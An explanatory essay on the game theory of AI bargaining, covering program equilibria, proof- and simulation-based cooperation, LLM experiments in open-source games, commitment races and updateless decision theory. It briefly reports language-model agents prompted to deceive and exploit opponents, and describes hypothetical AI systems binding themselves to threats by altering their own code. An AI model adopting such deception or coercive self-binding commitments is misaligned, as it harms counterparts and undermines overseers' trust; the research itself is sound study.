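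In the $10 game, a proposer choosing between keeping $8 and keeping $5 has reason to keep $5 only if they expect the responder to refuse the higher demand at least 37.5% of the time. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the responder refuses it about 37.8% of the time, so expecting that rule supports an even split. But other beliefs support other splits, and Spohn and colleagues acknowledge that every division would be a dependency equilibrium if the proposer could choose among many.

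Dependency equilibrium doesn't narrow the set of outcomes in bargaining, because every Nash equilibrium of the demand game is also a dependency equilibrium. Spohn and colleagues also prove that any outcome at least as good for everyone as some dependency equilibrium is itself a dependency equilibrium. Efficient outcomes are therefore always available to players who reason in this way, but the result doesn't give them a way to choose among these outcomes.

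A player can expect at least as much as it could guarantee itself whatever the other did. In the $5-or-$8 example, yielding guarantees $2. This minimum rules out any outcome in which deadlock is certain, but allows the even split and both $8–$2 splits.

Most other games also have far more dependency equilibria than Nash equilibria. Portakal and Sturmfels (2022) note in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* that a game with typical payoffs has only finitely many Nash equilibria. Dependency equilibria, however, usually form continuous families. When two players have ten actions each and might take any of them, Spohn and colleagues count 100 unknown probabilities and only 19 equations to determine them.

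Treutlein (2023) ran into the same problem in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which studies agents in distant parts of the universe who can't communicate but might cooperate because they reason alike. He shows that any outcome that is better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium, even when the agents are unsure of each other's values. Nash's bargaining solution is therefore one such equilibrium among many. Treutlein uses bargaining theory to choose among them, and suggests that Nash's solution might serve as a focal point.

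Spohn put dependency equilibria aside for years because he doubted that they made sense. The players choose separately, so it seems impossible for each choice to depend on the other. He answers that two choices can be correlated because they have a common cause. The two prisoners in the original story may have committed crimes together for years and come to think alike, and the police don't undo this by putting them in separate cells.

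A common cause explains how the correlation could arise without either choice causing the other. This doesn't fully answer Gibbard, because the parasite in the cat example is also a common cause, and it gives nobody a reason to avoid the cat. Spohn argues that players can choose to maintain or break the link between them, and that it is rational to maintain it if they can. But a prisoner who could break the link without his partner noticing would do better by defecting while his partner cooperated. The link gives him a reason to cooperate only if his partner's choice would change along with his own.

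### When two programs cannot both predict each other

Mutual prediction also has a logical limit, even for programs that can read each other's code. Gibbard takes the argument for this limit from a 1966 paper by David Lewis and Jane Richardson and illustrates it with ampeh, a game that girls play in Ghana. Two players clap, jump and land on one foot. One tries to land on the same foot as the other, who tries to avoid this.

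Gibbard imagines two robots playing the game, each able to see the other's program. Amma wants the feet to match and Akua wants them to differ. Either robot could get the result she wants if she worked out the other's choice in time. The feet can't both match and differ, so at least one robot must fail to predict the other in time, even though she has all the information she needs.

A more powerful program might predict both robots, but it could face an opponent that it found equally hard to predict. Gibbard concludes that no program is ideally powerful, since for every program there could be a more powerful one. The argument applies to programs that can't randomize. A robot that chose its foot by a truly random process would be unpredictable however much computing power its opponent had. In practice, so would a robot that used an ordinary calculation it could keep hidden.

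Bargainers' aims are only partly opposed, so the argument doesn't show that they can't predict each other. In ampeh, whichever feet the robots land on, one of them would rather have chosen differently. In Chicken, if one agent demands $8 and the other yields, both can have predicted this correctly and neither has a reason to switch. But they could equally well have predicted the reverse. Two identical agents that don't randomize can't reach either outcome, because they always make the same choice. Suppose both run the program "demand $8 if the other will yield, and otherwise yield". If each tries to simulate the other, neither simulation finishes, because each has to include the other. More abstract reasoning can't give them a correct prediction either, because if both predict that the other will yield, both demand $8, and if both predict that the other will demand $8, both yield.

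Prediction is also less useful in Chicken than in ampeh. In ampeh, a robot that can predict its opponent always wins. In Chicken, an agent that correctly predicts a demand for $8 and best-responds to it gets $2, while the agent that made the demand gets $8 without predicting anything.

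## What agents can secure by reading each other's programs

Two programs that try to predict each other by simulation may never finish, and in Chicken they can't both predict correctly if they follow the same rule. But theorists have found ways for programs to cooperate by reading each other. In the program games they study, each player submits a program, which receives the text of the other player's program and then acts for its player. This is about the best setting for an agent that wants to influence its counterpart, because the counterpart's program receives the agent's whole policy before acting.

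A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could gain by submitting a different program while the other player's stays the same. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes this as a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. The actions the programs take need not be an equilibrium of the original game.

### Cooperation between copies

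In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent can pay $1 to give the other $3. In the 1980s, McAfee and Howard each described a program that pays if and only if the other program's text is identical to its own. A program can refer to its own text using a standard technique from the theory of computation. Tennenholtz presented the same program in 2004, in the paper that introduced program equilibrium. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot.

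If both players submit CliqueBot, each ends up $2 ahead. A player who submits anything else against CliqueBot receives no payment and so gets $0 at best. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to submit CliqueBot, even though paying is never a best response in the ordinary game.

An agent doesn't need LDT to see the advantage of this. The text it submits is an input to the counterpart's program, so a different text would cause a different reply. In Gibbard's terms, "if I submitted another program, the other would not pay" is true on the subjunctive reading, and a causal decision theorist can accept it. This also holds for the more sophisticated programs described below. But the agent's choice doesn't affect which program the counterpart submits, because each player chooses a program without seeing the other's, and the programs read each other only once both are final.

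CliqueBot is also fragile. If one player adds a comment to the code, the two programs no longer match and neither cooperates, even though the comment doesn't change how the code runs. A player could give the program a list of acceptable programs, but someone would have to work out in advance which ones belong on it. Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could determine for itself whether another program would cooperate.

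### Cooperation by proof

Their FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will pay it. It pays if it finds one and doesn't otherwise. As long as its proof system never proves anything false, FairBot never pays a program that doesn't pay in return.

When two FairBots meet, both pay, though this is less obvious. Each pays only if it can prove that the other pays, so it seems equally consistent for neither to pay. Barasz and colleagues reproduce Vladimir Slepnev's proof that both do. Let P be the statement "both programs pay".

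1. The code of each program shows that it pays if there is a proof that the other pays.
2. A proof of P would include a proof that each program pays. Both would therefore pay, and P would be true.
3. The system can work this out from the code, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
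5. A proof of P therefore exists. Both programs find it, and both pay.

The surprising step is Löb's theorem, whose proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose there is a proof of L. The system can check that proof, so it can prove that L is provable. Together, the two proofs give a proof of P, and we already know that P is true if it is provable. So if L is provable, P is true, which is what L states. This proves L, so L is provable and P follows.

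No matching argument shows that both programs refuse to pay, because FairBot searches only for a proof that the other program pays, and refuses if it finds none.

Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use somewhat different proof systems. A practical FairBot would have to limit the length of the proofs it searches, and the result still holds if the limit is large enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since verified results of this kind with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

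FairBot also pays programs that would pay it regardless. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste and offer PrudentBot, which also requires proof that the other program would refuse to pay one that never pays. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but when a program always pays, PrudentBot takes its $3 and gives nothing back. A similar program in a bargain could read that its counterpart yields to everyone and demand nearly the whole $10, so a program that yields can lose even more when its code is visible.

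Barasz and colleagues don't claim their results imply that intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs need a perfectly reliable exchange of code and might need an impractical amount of computation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) adds that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the other program's output if that program is a large neural network.

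### Cooperation by simulation

Oesterheld proposed a different repair in 2019, which Cooper and colleagues describe. His program pays immediately with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies its action. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of the programs pays without simulating anything. The program simulating it then pays too, as does each earlier program in the chain, so both players always pay. With a 5% chance of stopping at each step, a chain contains 19 simulations on average.

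Suppose a player submits another program instead, which pays with probability q. Oesterheld's program pays it with probability 0.05 + 0.95q, so the player averages

3 × (0.05 + 0.95q) − q = 0.15 + 1.85q.

The player earns the most when q is 1, getting the same $2 as before. A player who never pays earns only 15 cents. Unlike FairBot, this program occasionally pays a program that never pays back, which costs it five cents on average. But it only has to run the other program, not prove anything about it.

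The same technique lets the two programs that each demand $8 if the other will yield, and otherwise yield, finish running, but it doesn't coordinate them. Suppose each demands $8 immediately 5% of the time and otherwise simulates the other. A program then demands $8 after an even number of simulations and yields after an odd number, so it demands $8 about 51% of the time. The two programs' simulations are independent, so both demand $8 about 26% of the time. Each player averages about $3.69, compared with $5 from an even split. Copying works in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the players want to take the same action. In Chicken, one player has to yield when the other demands $8, and simulation doesn't determine which one.

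### Every division of the $10 can be an equilibrium

In the $10 demand game, programs can support any division at all. Let x be any amount from $0 to $10, and suppose the players submit these programs:

- Player 1's program A demands x if the other program is B, and otherwise demands $10.
- Player 2's program B demands 10 − x if the other program is A, and otherwise demands $10.

If both players do this, the demands add up to $10, and they get x and 10 − x. If player 1 submits any program other than A, B detects this and demands $10. Player 1 then gets nothing, because any demand above zero takes the total over $10, and a demand of zero earns zero. Player 1 therefore can't gain by changing programs, and the same argument applies to player 2, so A and B are in equilibrium whatever x is.

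The ordinary demand game already had an equilibrium for every division of the full $10. Programs add many equilibria that waste money. For example, two programs are in equilibrium if each demands $3 when facing the other and $10 when facing any different program, leaving $4 unclaimed. Without programs, either player could gain by demanding $7 instead. Here, a player who switched to a program that demands $7 would face a demand for $10, and both would get nothing.

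Tennenholtz proved a general version, called a folk theorem after similar results about repeated games. As Cooper and colleagues state it, with some restrictions to ensure the programs finish, a set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if the players could produce them on average by choosing their actions independently, at random if necessary. They are individually rational if each player gets at least its minimax payoff, the lowest amount the others can hold it to when it best-responds to them. The minimax payoff is zero in the demand game, because the other player can demand everything, and $2 in the $5-or-$8 example, because yielding guarantees that amount.

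Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet (2010) proved a folk theorem for conditional commitments, in which each agent's commitment depends on the commitments of others. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, note that commitment is voluntary in this model, so a player can still choose to play the original game without committing. Schelling's bargainers by letter could have used such commitments. If the buyer had written "I will pay $17,500 if you have agreed to sell at that price" and the seller had made the matching promise, both could have safely signed at the same time. But they would first have needed to have the same price in mind.

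Zhu and colleagues object that agents may be unwilling or unable to reveal their code or their full conditional strategies. In their alternative, each agent proposes its own action, sees what the others propose and decides whether to be bound. The proposals take effect only if everyone agrees, and otherwise all the agents choose freely. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma under these rules. In the demand game, the rules would stop two agents from binding themselves to $8 each, but an agent that rejected the other's proposal would be back in the original game.

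Programs that search for proofs have the same difficulty in bargaining. Suppose one program demands $8 if it can prove that the other will demand at most $2, and another demands $2 if it can prove that the other will demand at most $8. Each demands $10 if it finds no proof. By the same reasoning as for FairBot, they settle on $8 and $2, even if their code is written differently. But suppose the second program instead demands $5 if it can prove that the other will demand at most $5. The first program never demands less than $8 and the second never demands less than $5, so neither can find the proof it needs. Both demand $10 and get nothing. Searching for proofs therefore doesn't resolve differences over the split, which Barasz and colleagues list as an open problem. They note that programs modelled on FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining game, but they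 don't show how to resolve that game.

### Which divisions simulation can support

Tennenholtz's proof relies on programs that compare their own text with the other program's. Cooper and colleagues asked whether programs that simulate each other could support all the same outcomes without being so fragile. Oesterheld's simulating program can't support them all, because it behaves like a player in a repeated game who remembers only the other's last move.

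Their own program first picks a random position in an imaginary repeated game. It then simulates all the players at every earlier position and responds to that history. If the programs share a source of random numbers, they can support any payoffs that give each player more than its minimax payoff, including averages that depend on a joint coin toss. In Chicken, for example, a shared coin could determine who demands $8.

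Even without shared random numbers, the new program supports some equilibria that Oesterheld's can't. In one example, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending doubles the money to $6, and player 2 then returns either $4 or $2. Cooper and colleagues find an equilibrium in which player 1 sends the money and player 2 returns each amount about half the time. Oesterheld's program can't support any equilibrium in which player 1 sends the money and player 2 randomizes. In the equilibrium Cooper and colleagues find, player 1 averages about $3, the same as from keeping the money, so player 2 gets nearly all of the $3 gain. Tennenholtz's theorem also allows an equilibrium in which player 2 always returns $4, so reading each other's programs doesn't determine how the players share the gain.

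But simulation without shared random numbers can't support every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which three pirates share 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who tries to run off with more gets 14, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. This threat deters a pirate from always running off, but a pirate can gain by submitting a program that runs off three quarters of the time. The other two programs simulate it separately, and each catches it three quarters of the time, so both hire a lawyer only 56% of the time. The dishonest pirate then averages 10.75 pieces. The others could respond by running off too, but the dishonest pirate would still average more than 10.

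### Programs written without knowledge of each other

The folk theorems establish which pairs of programs are stable, but not how two players who write their programs separately would arrive at a matching pair. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies players who each choose the best program given their beliefs about what program the other will submit, though those beliefs may be wrong.

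In their example, two people have AI assistants negotiate the time of a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. Failing to agree is worth nothing. The first person thinks the second will probably submit a flexible program that accepts slot 1 if it meets the program "always slot 1" and otherwise insists on slot 2, so the first person's best choice is to submit "always slot 1". If the second person likewise thinks the first will probably submit a flexible program, they submit "always slot 2", and the two fail to agree. Each program could read the other's code, but neither was written to use it.

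These beliefs don't have to be extreme. Suppose the first person thinks the other program is flexible with probability q and otherwise always chooses slot 2. Submitting "always slot 1" earns 3q on average, while "always slot 2" earns 1 for certain. Insisting on slot 1 is better if q is more than one third. DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that renegotiate when their demands clash, which can reduce the loss.

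No program does best against every other, so an agent can't avoid the problem by finding one. Barasz and colleagues point out that a program can reward or punish any feature of another program's text. In the demand game, someone could write a program that demands $10 when it faces one particular text and $1 when it faces any other. Any program an agent submits might have that text, which would leave the agent with nothing.

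The folk theorems also assume that the players know each other's payoffs. A program's text need not reveal how much its player values a deal. Suppose the buyer of the $5,000 car might value it at either $6,000 or $8,000. An even split of the gain would mean a price of $5,500 in the first case and $6,500 in the second. Both kinds of buyer could submit the program "pay at most $5,500", so the seller could learn from the program what the buyer will do but not whether that price is fair. If the seller's program insists on $6,500, a buyer who values the car at $6,000 will not buy it.

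### Tests with visible programs

In 2013, entrants in an open tournament submitted programs that could read each other's code. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), attempts to analyse opponents went so badly that the top three programs were ones that ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models have since made it much easier to write, and to interpret, programs that read other programs.

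Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models could understand such code. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked each model whether a given program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Programs that randomize were harder to classify. If two programs in the demand game each independently recognized a suitable partner 88% of the time, they would reach a deal only 77% of the time.

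The researchers then had Kimi K2 agents write programs to play each other. A match had ten stages, and in each stage the programs played ten rounds of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, a grid game in which taking the other player's coins hurts that player. Before writing a new program, an agent could read its opponent's previous one. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. Each pairing played ten matches.

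All three kinds of agent scored highest against the cooperative ones. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but didn't score much higher than those opponents. Programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage and relied more on the history of play after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, often resembling Tit for Tat, which copies the opponent's last move. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate competition over many generations, the agents that only maximized their payoff took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. Because the matches were repeated, much of the cooperation could have come from ordinary reciprocity rather than from reading code.

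Later work has extended these tests to other games and to weaker forms of transparency. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models repeatedly rewrite a program as a best response to the other player's code. They report that this solved several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that receive only partial information about each other, for example when one can query another but not see its code. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, which did not use language models, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in simulated populations where successful programs spread.

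Glass comes closest to testing division. One player, the dictator, has a sum of money and either shares it equally or keeps it all. Each player's strategy is a short document in plain English, and the dictator's decision can depend on the recipient's document. A language model reads both documents and applies the dictator's strategy. Glass entered nine strategies in a tournament where each played both roles against every other and against itself. A strategy called Mirror, which shares only with those that would share with it, came first with 59.1 points. Always sharing earned 48.1, and always taking earned the lowest score, 40.4. Two other language models agreed with the first on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions.

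Glass thinks this environment rewards functional decision theory, a version of LDT, because a causal agent deciding each case separately would always take the money. But a causal agent choosing which document to submit would also have reason to choose a conditional one, because other dictators will read it. So the result gives an agent a reason to adopt a policy before others read it, but doesn't help decide between the theories.

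When Glass simulated strong competition among the nine strategies, two mixtures were stable. One included a strategy that refuses to share with those who share unconditionally. The other included a strategy that protects them by treating each recipient as that recipient would treat someone who always shares. These two strategies punish each other, and which mixture emerged depended largely on how common each strategy was at the start. About 80% of random starting populations ended in the first mixture.

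None of these experiments tests bargaining. In Glass's game, the recipient can't refuse, and the dictator can only give half or nothing. Even with only two options, the rules don't determine what happens when two Mirrors meet, because sharing and taking are both consistent with their instructions. The language model acting as judge chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the judge rather than the strategies. If the documents could name any share of the money, a judge might have to choose among many consistent divisions.

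## Committing before learning what the other side demands

The rules of a program game fix when each player stops learning and commits. Bargainers outside such games choose this for themselves and may have reason to commit very early.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. If such an agent learns that its counterpart is bound to demand $8 of the $10 they are dividing, it takes the remaining $2, even if the counterpart committed in order to exploit it. It would make the same commitment itself if it expected the counterpart to give way. Kokotajlo calls these agents both cowards and bullies. When two of them meet, the one that commits first largely controls what the other does, so each wants to commit before it learns what the other has done.

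If both bargainers commit without knowing what the other demands, they can deadlock, as in the classical models of simultaneous commitment. Kokotajlo adds that haste also makes the commitments worse. Suppose that two AI systems think briefly about game theory, and each resolves to protect itself by punishing anyone who tries to bully it. They use slightly different formulas for a fair division, and each considers it bullying to demand more than its own formula allows. Many years later they meet and end up at war.

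One objection is that agents this capable would see the danger and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the race rewards agents for committing before they become that capable. They would all benefit if everyone learned more first, but each gains by committing earlier.

Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that people can't bind themselves at will. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately she couldn't make the threat binding. An AI system might be able to bind itself by altering its own code, and others might find its commitments easier to verify. Some AI systems might also be hard to retaliate against or have little reason to protect a reputation.

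An agent foolish enough to fall for the argument "commit now, before it's too late" might fall for many similar arguments and so be too incompetent to do much harm. Kokotajlo hopes so but wouldn't count on it. He isn't certain that commitment races are a serious problem, and Yudkowsky thinks they occur only between agents who respond foolishly to commitments.

### What "first" means

"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, which can differ from the order in which they act. Suppose agent A acts on Monday and agent B on Friday, with no contact between them. On the Sunday before, A works out how B reasons and concludes that B will demand $8 whatever A does, so A settles for $2. Although B acts four days after A, B committed first in Kokotajlo's sense, because A's choice depended on B's and not the other way around.

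An agent can weaken its bargaining position by thinking about its counterpart's incentives, because this lets it roughly predict what the counterpart will demand. If the agent gives in to demands it predicts, and the counterpart foresees this, the agent is as easy to exploit as one that gives in to announced demands. The agent then has a reason to stop thinking and commit while it still knows very little.

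In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni finds talk of moving first too vague and tries to specify what an agent loses by learning. In his example, Alice has registered her program on a trusted server, and Bob can look it up before he chooses his own. Alice's program can tell whether he looked. She reasons that if he did, he probably wanted to fit his demand to hers, so she can safely ask for more. She adds a clause that raises her demand if Bob looks.

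In the $5-or-$8 game, suppose the clause raises Alice's demand to $8. Bob gets $2 if he looks. If he thinks the chance of a clash is below 60%, he does better on average to insist on $5 without looking, by the same calculation as for insisting and yielding.

Bob could instead submit a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands are incompatible. But Alice has the same reason to add a clause that demands more from such programs. Bob may therefore prefer a program that never adjusts, despite the risk.

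Bob should avoid information about Alice only if using it would lead her to demand more. Suppose Alice offers to take part in a procedure that would limit the damage from a clash. DiGiovanni objects to concluding that Bob will ignore the offer just because he wants to move first, since this doesn't explain why responding would make Bob worse off.

### Deciding as if one had not learned

If acting on what it learns makes an agent exploitable, the agent could still learn but follow the policy it would have chosen beforehand. Updateless agents do this. The standard example is a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. Someone who can predict your behavior perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks you for $100. On tails, he gives you $1,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on heads.

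Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average (½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100), and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An updateless agent judges policies by its prior, the probabilities it assigned before the toss, so it pays.

Updatelessness seems to make commitment races unnecessary, because an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes and then do what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

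*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* accepts part of this argument. DiGiovanni assumes that an agent can reason this way at the critical moment and that others can see that it does. He considers both big assumptions, because updating works well for most other decisions and an agent might find it hard to stop updating. If both hold, an agent can avoid commitments that result from an oversight. For example, an agent might have settled on one formula for fair division only because it hadn't thought of the one its counterpart uses. If a wiser version of its past self would have agreed to accept either formula, the agent can now accept either.

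But an updateless agent may still want to keep its demand independent of its counterpart's. If both agents do this, they are effectively playing Chicken, with each choosing its move without looking at the other's.

For example, suppose each agent in the $5-or-$8 game starts with the same prior: a 70% chance that its counterpart will yield to a fixed demand for $8 but demand $8 from anyone who adapts, and a 30% chance that its counterpart will insist on $5 whatever happens. Under this prior, a fixed demand for $8 gets an average of 0.7 × $8 = $5.60. Insisting on $5 always gets $5, and adapting gets an average of 0.7 × $2 + 0.3 × $5 = $2.90. Both agents therefore demand $8 and get nothing. Even if each finds out beforehand what the other will do, neither changes its demand, because each chose a policy of not adapting based on its prior.

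This result depends on the belief that adapting invites higher demands. If an agent thought its willingness to adapt made no difference to its counterpart, it would expect $8 from those who yield and $5 from those who insist, an average of $7.10. An updateless agent with that belief would look at the other side's demand first, and would take $2 if it saw a demand for $8.

Accurate priors wouldn't prevent the deadlock either. Suppose everyone knows that 30% of a population demands $8 and the rest yield. Two agents who demand $8 meet in 9% of random pairings and get nothing. Demanding $8 still averages $5.60, while yielding averages $4.10, so yielding agents have reason to switch. As they switch, deadlock becomes more common, until 60% demand $8 and the two policies do equally well. This is the same proportion as in the equilibrium where players choose at random between demands of $2 and $8.

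Agents with different priors can also make incompatible demands. An agent that thinks only half of its counterparts will yield and the rest will insist on $5 does better by insisting on $5 too. But it gets nothing when it meets an agent with the 70% prior.

DiGiovanni doubts that experience would reliably bring priors together. An agent's past choices reflected what it then believed about others, and it may have revised those beliefs since. Most of its past bargains may also have had lower stakes. An agent cannot always predict others by asking what it would do in their place, because there may be several clusters of rational agents who reason differently. It might predict others in its own cluster very well and the rest badly. Agents may also avoid learning what the other side has actually decided, which is the most useful evidence, until they have committed.

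### Revising the prior after a surprise

A prior can also be bad because the agent hasn't thought of some possibility, which is more likely if it commits in a hurry. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, distinguish two ways an updateless agent can respond when it later discovers such a possibility. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the start, given what it has now thought of, and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior.

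One example is a game of Chicken in which Alice faces a predictor. The predictor moves before Alice, but it foresees her policy and chooses its best response to it. Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and it goes straight, and −10 if they crash. If her policy is always to go straight, the predictor swerves and she gets 0.

Some predictors, however, may be "crazy" and go straight whatever Alice's policy is. If Alice meets one with probability p, she gets −10p on average by always going straight. If her policy is to swerve whenever the predictor goes straight, she gets −1 for certain, because an ordinary predictor foresees this and goes straight, just as a crazy one does. Alice should therefore be willing to swerve if p is above 10%.

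Now suppose Alice plans to go straight without having thought of crazy predictors. She then sees the predictor go straight, which she had assumed wouldn't happen, and realizes it might be crazy. A closed-minded Alice goes straight anyway and crashes. An open-minded Alice works out what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start. If she decides on 50%, a policy of always going straight would have averaged −5, so she swerves and gets −1.

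An ordinary predictor can exploit this. If it knows that Alice is open-minded, it can go straight to make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. She then gets −1 from a predictor that would have swerved for a closed-minded agent. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always follow the best policy under its revised prior and also be safe from such exploitation. They describe a second open-minded agent that revises its policy only when doing so can't make it exploitable. They prefer the first agent, because an agent that accepts its revised prior should also accept some exploitation if the alternative is worse on average.

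A reader of *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. The reply was that the open-minded agent gives up no expected value in the relevant sense. Both claims are partly true with the numbers above, since being open-minded raises Alice's average from −5 to −1 by her revised prior but lowers her result from 0 to −1 against an ordinary predictor. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) also supports the open-minded version of updateless decision theory (UDT), and begins from a counterfactual mugging repeated on a single coin toss.

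Open-mindedness can also start a new race to commit. An agent that surprises others with a strange commitment can make them revise their priors and therefore their policies. Each agent then has a reason to adopt strange commitments before learning what the others have adopted. An open-minded agent might protect itself by becoming closed-minded. Macé and colleagues suggest that it might want to if, for example, others could simulate a closed-minded policy more easily, which would make that policy a more effective commitment.

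### Whether an agent can learn without becoming exploitable

Critics of updatelessness argue that no agent can completely avoid a trade-off here. If an agent lets its decision depend on information, it can respond better to its situation, but others may exploit that dependence. This applies to the results of calculations as well as to observations. The counterfactual mugging could depend on whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd instead of on a coin toss. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit is in the same position as someone waiting for the toss, and would profit from a policy of paying. Calculating the digit could remove the motive to pay, but the digit might be useful for something else.

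An agent can't safely put off deciding which information to use until it has learned everything. If the decision depends on what it has learned, others can exploit that dependence. If it doesn't, the agent has in effect decided what to ignore while it still knew little. The critics conclude that no rule about what to ignore works for every prior, so agents with different priors may adopt different rules and clash.

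Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent should never need to fear information, because it reacts to whatever it learns in the way its past self would have wanted. The critics agree that such an agent can learn safely, but argue that its past self had to choose which information should affect which decisions, and could have chosen badly.

One proposed compromise is to update on the results of calculations but not on observations. An agent that did this would never have a reason to avoid thinking, so it would have no reason to commit before thinking the matter through. It would sometimes lose money on bets like the one about pi, but such bets may be rare. However, other agents might not follow the rule, and they could exploit those that did. The rule's appeal depends on how many others adopt it, so choosing whether to adopt it is another problem of equilibrium selection.

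Another proposal treats the choice of decision theory as a strategic move. Suppose Alice and Bob are writing programs that will read each other's code and then play Chicken. If Alice's program always swerves when Bob's code shows that it will go straight, Bob should submit a program that always goes straight and make this as obvious as possible.

Alice can remove this incentive with a program that first tries to coordinate on an outcome that is good for both. If the two programs aim for different outcomes, hers falls back on something like Yudkowsky's acceptance rule and keeps Bob's average payoff slightly below what he would have got from the outcome hers aimed for. Bob also has no reason to avoid learning about her program, because she rewards counterparts who coordinate with her. But like Yudkowsky's rule, the fallback influences Bob only if he chooses his program in response to hers.

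More intelligent bargainers may not find it easier to coordinate. As a Go program improves, it gets better at beating humans but not at beating a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. Bargaining may be partly like playing a copy. More capable agents can find better ways to coordinate, but they can also find better ways to manipulate the procedure for a slightly larger share. Anyone who expects them to coordinate easily is assuming that the first ability grows faster than the second, which may be true but needs an argument.

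It is also unclear which kind of agent would last longer. An agent that never adapts is betting heavily on its prior. It does very well if most others yield, but frequent clashes could ruin it. An agent that always adapts avoids clashes but may lose most of its resources to agents that never adapt.

### Whether any simple rule could work

Kokotajlo credits Wei Dai, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski with describing how updatelessness can lead to races. Dai, who has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, doubts that it has a good solution even in theory. Yudkowsky has explained what he would do in a particular game, but Dai doesn't know how to turn this into a general decision theory, even an informal one. Yudkowsky replied that he was only describing properties a solution would need. Dai suggests that everyone may end up just trying to win the races as cleverly as possible, or that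 there may be a messy mixture of racing and trading.

Kokotajlo partly agrees. He thinks there may be no simple algorithm like causal, evidential or updateless decision theory that does well in a realistic world, where many different agents learn about each other over time and can modify themselves. Many ordinary people might do better there than the best simple algorithm. He therefore proposes looking at other kinds of decision-maker, such as an idealized wise person with plenty of time and good tools, who could consult any decision theory when it seemed useful.

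He also suggests constraining an ordinary agent that maximizes expected value so that it rejects any action that amounts to letting someone exploit it. The agent could also put off thinking in detail about what hostile agents might commit to until it had studied bargaining in general. Human history would help with that study, because people from different cultures have tried many ideas of fairness on each other.

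DiGiovanni objected, as he does to the Fair Policy, that an exploiter could adopt a matching constraint against ever compromising. Kokotajlo answered that nobody can exploit an agent that never gives in, because exploitation has to benefit the exploiter. But he accepted that such an agent could suffer badly if it met others already committed to harming anyone who refused them. How much it would suffer depends on how common those others are.

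This is one reason for Kokotajlo's moderate optimism. High demands work when most counterparts adapt to them. If many counterparts have learned or evolved defenses against exploitation, high demands mostly lead to damaging fights, and others may join forces against whoever makes them. The 62.5% threshold illustrates the same point in a simple case. Kokotajlo therefore thinks that agents who understand commitment races will tend to stop choosing purely by consequences in his narrow sense. He expects advanced AI systems to handle the problem better than people do, but considers the remaining risk unacceptably high.

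Dai is less optimistic, because people often give in to threats and AI systems that learn from people or defer to them might be no better. Kokotajlo replied that most people would probably pay a ransom for a loved one, yet kidnapping is fairly rare because governments suppress it. This is a good reason to think a society can function even if many of its members would give in, but it is less reassuring about bargainers with no authority above them.

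### A proposed escape and its flaw

According to an argument from April 2025, very capable agents could easily escape commitment races because they don't need to hurry. An agent can safely think for as long as it likes about what to demand, provided it commits before simulating its counterpart closely enough to see the counterpart's commitment. It would realize that its counterpart is also committing without looking, so it would choose a demand that is likely to be compatible with the counterpart's, such as half.

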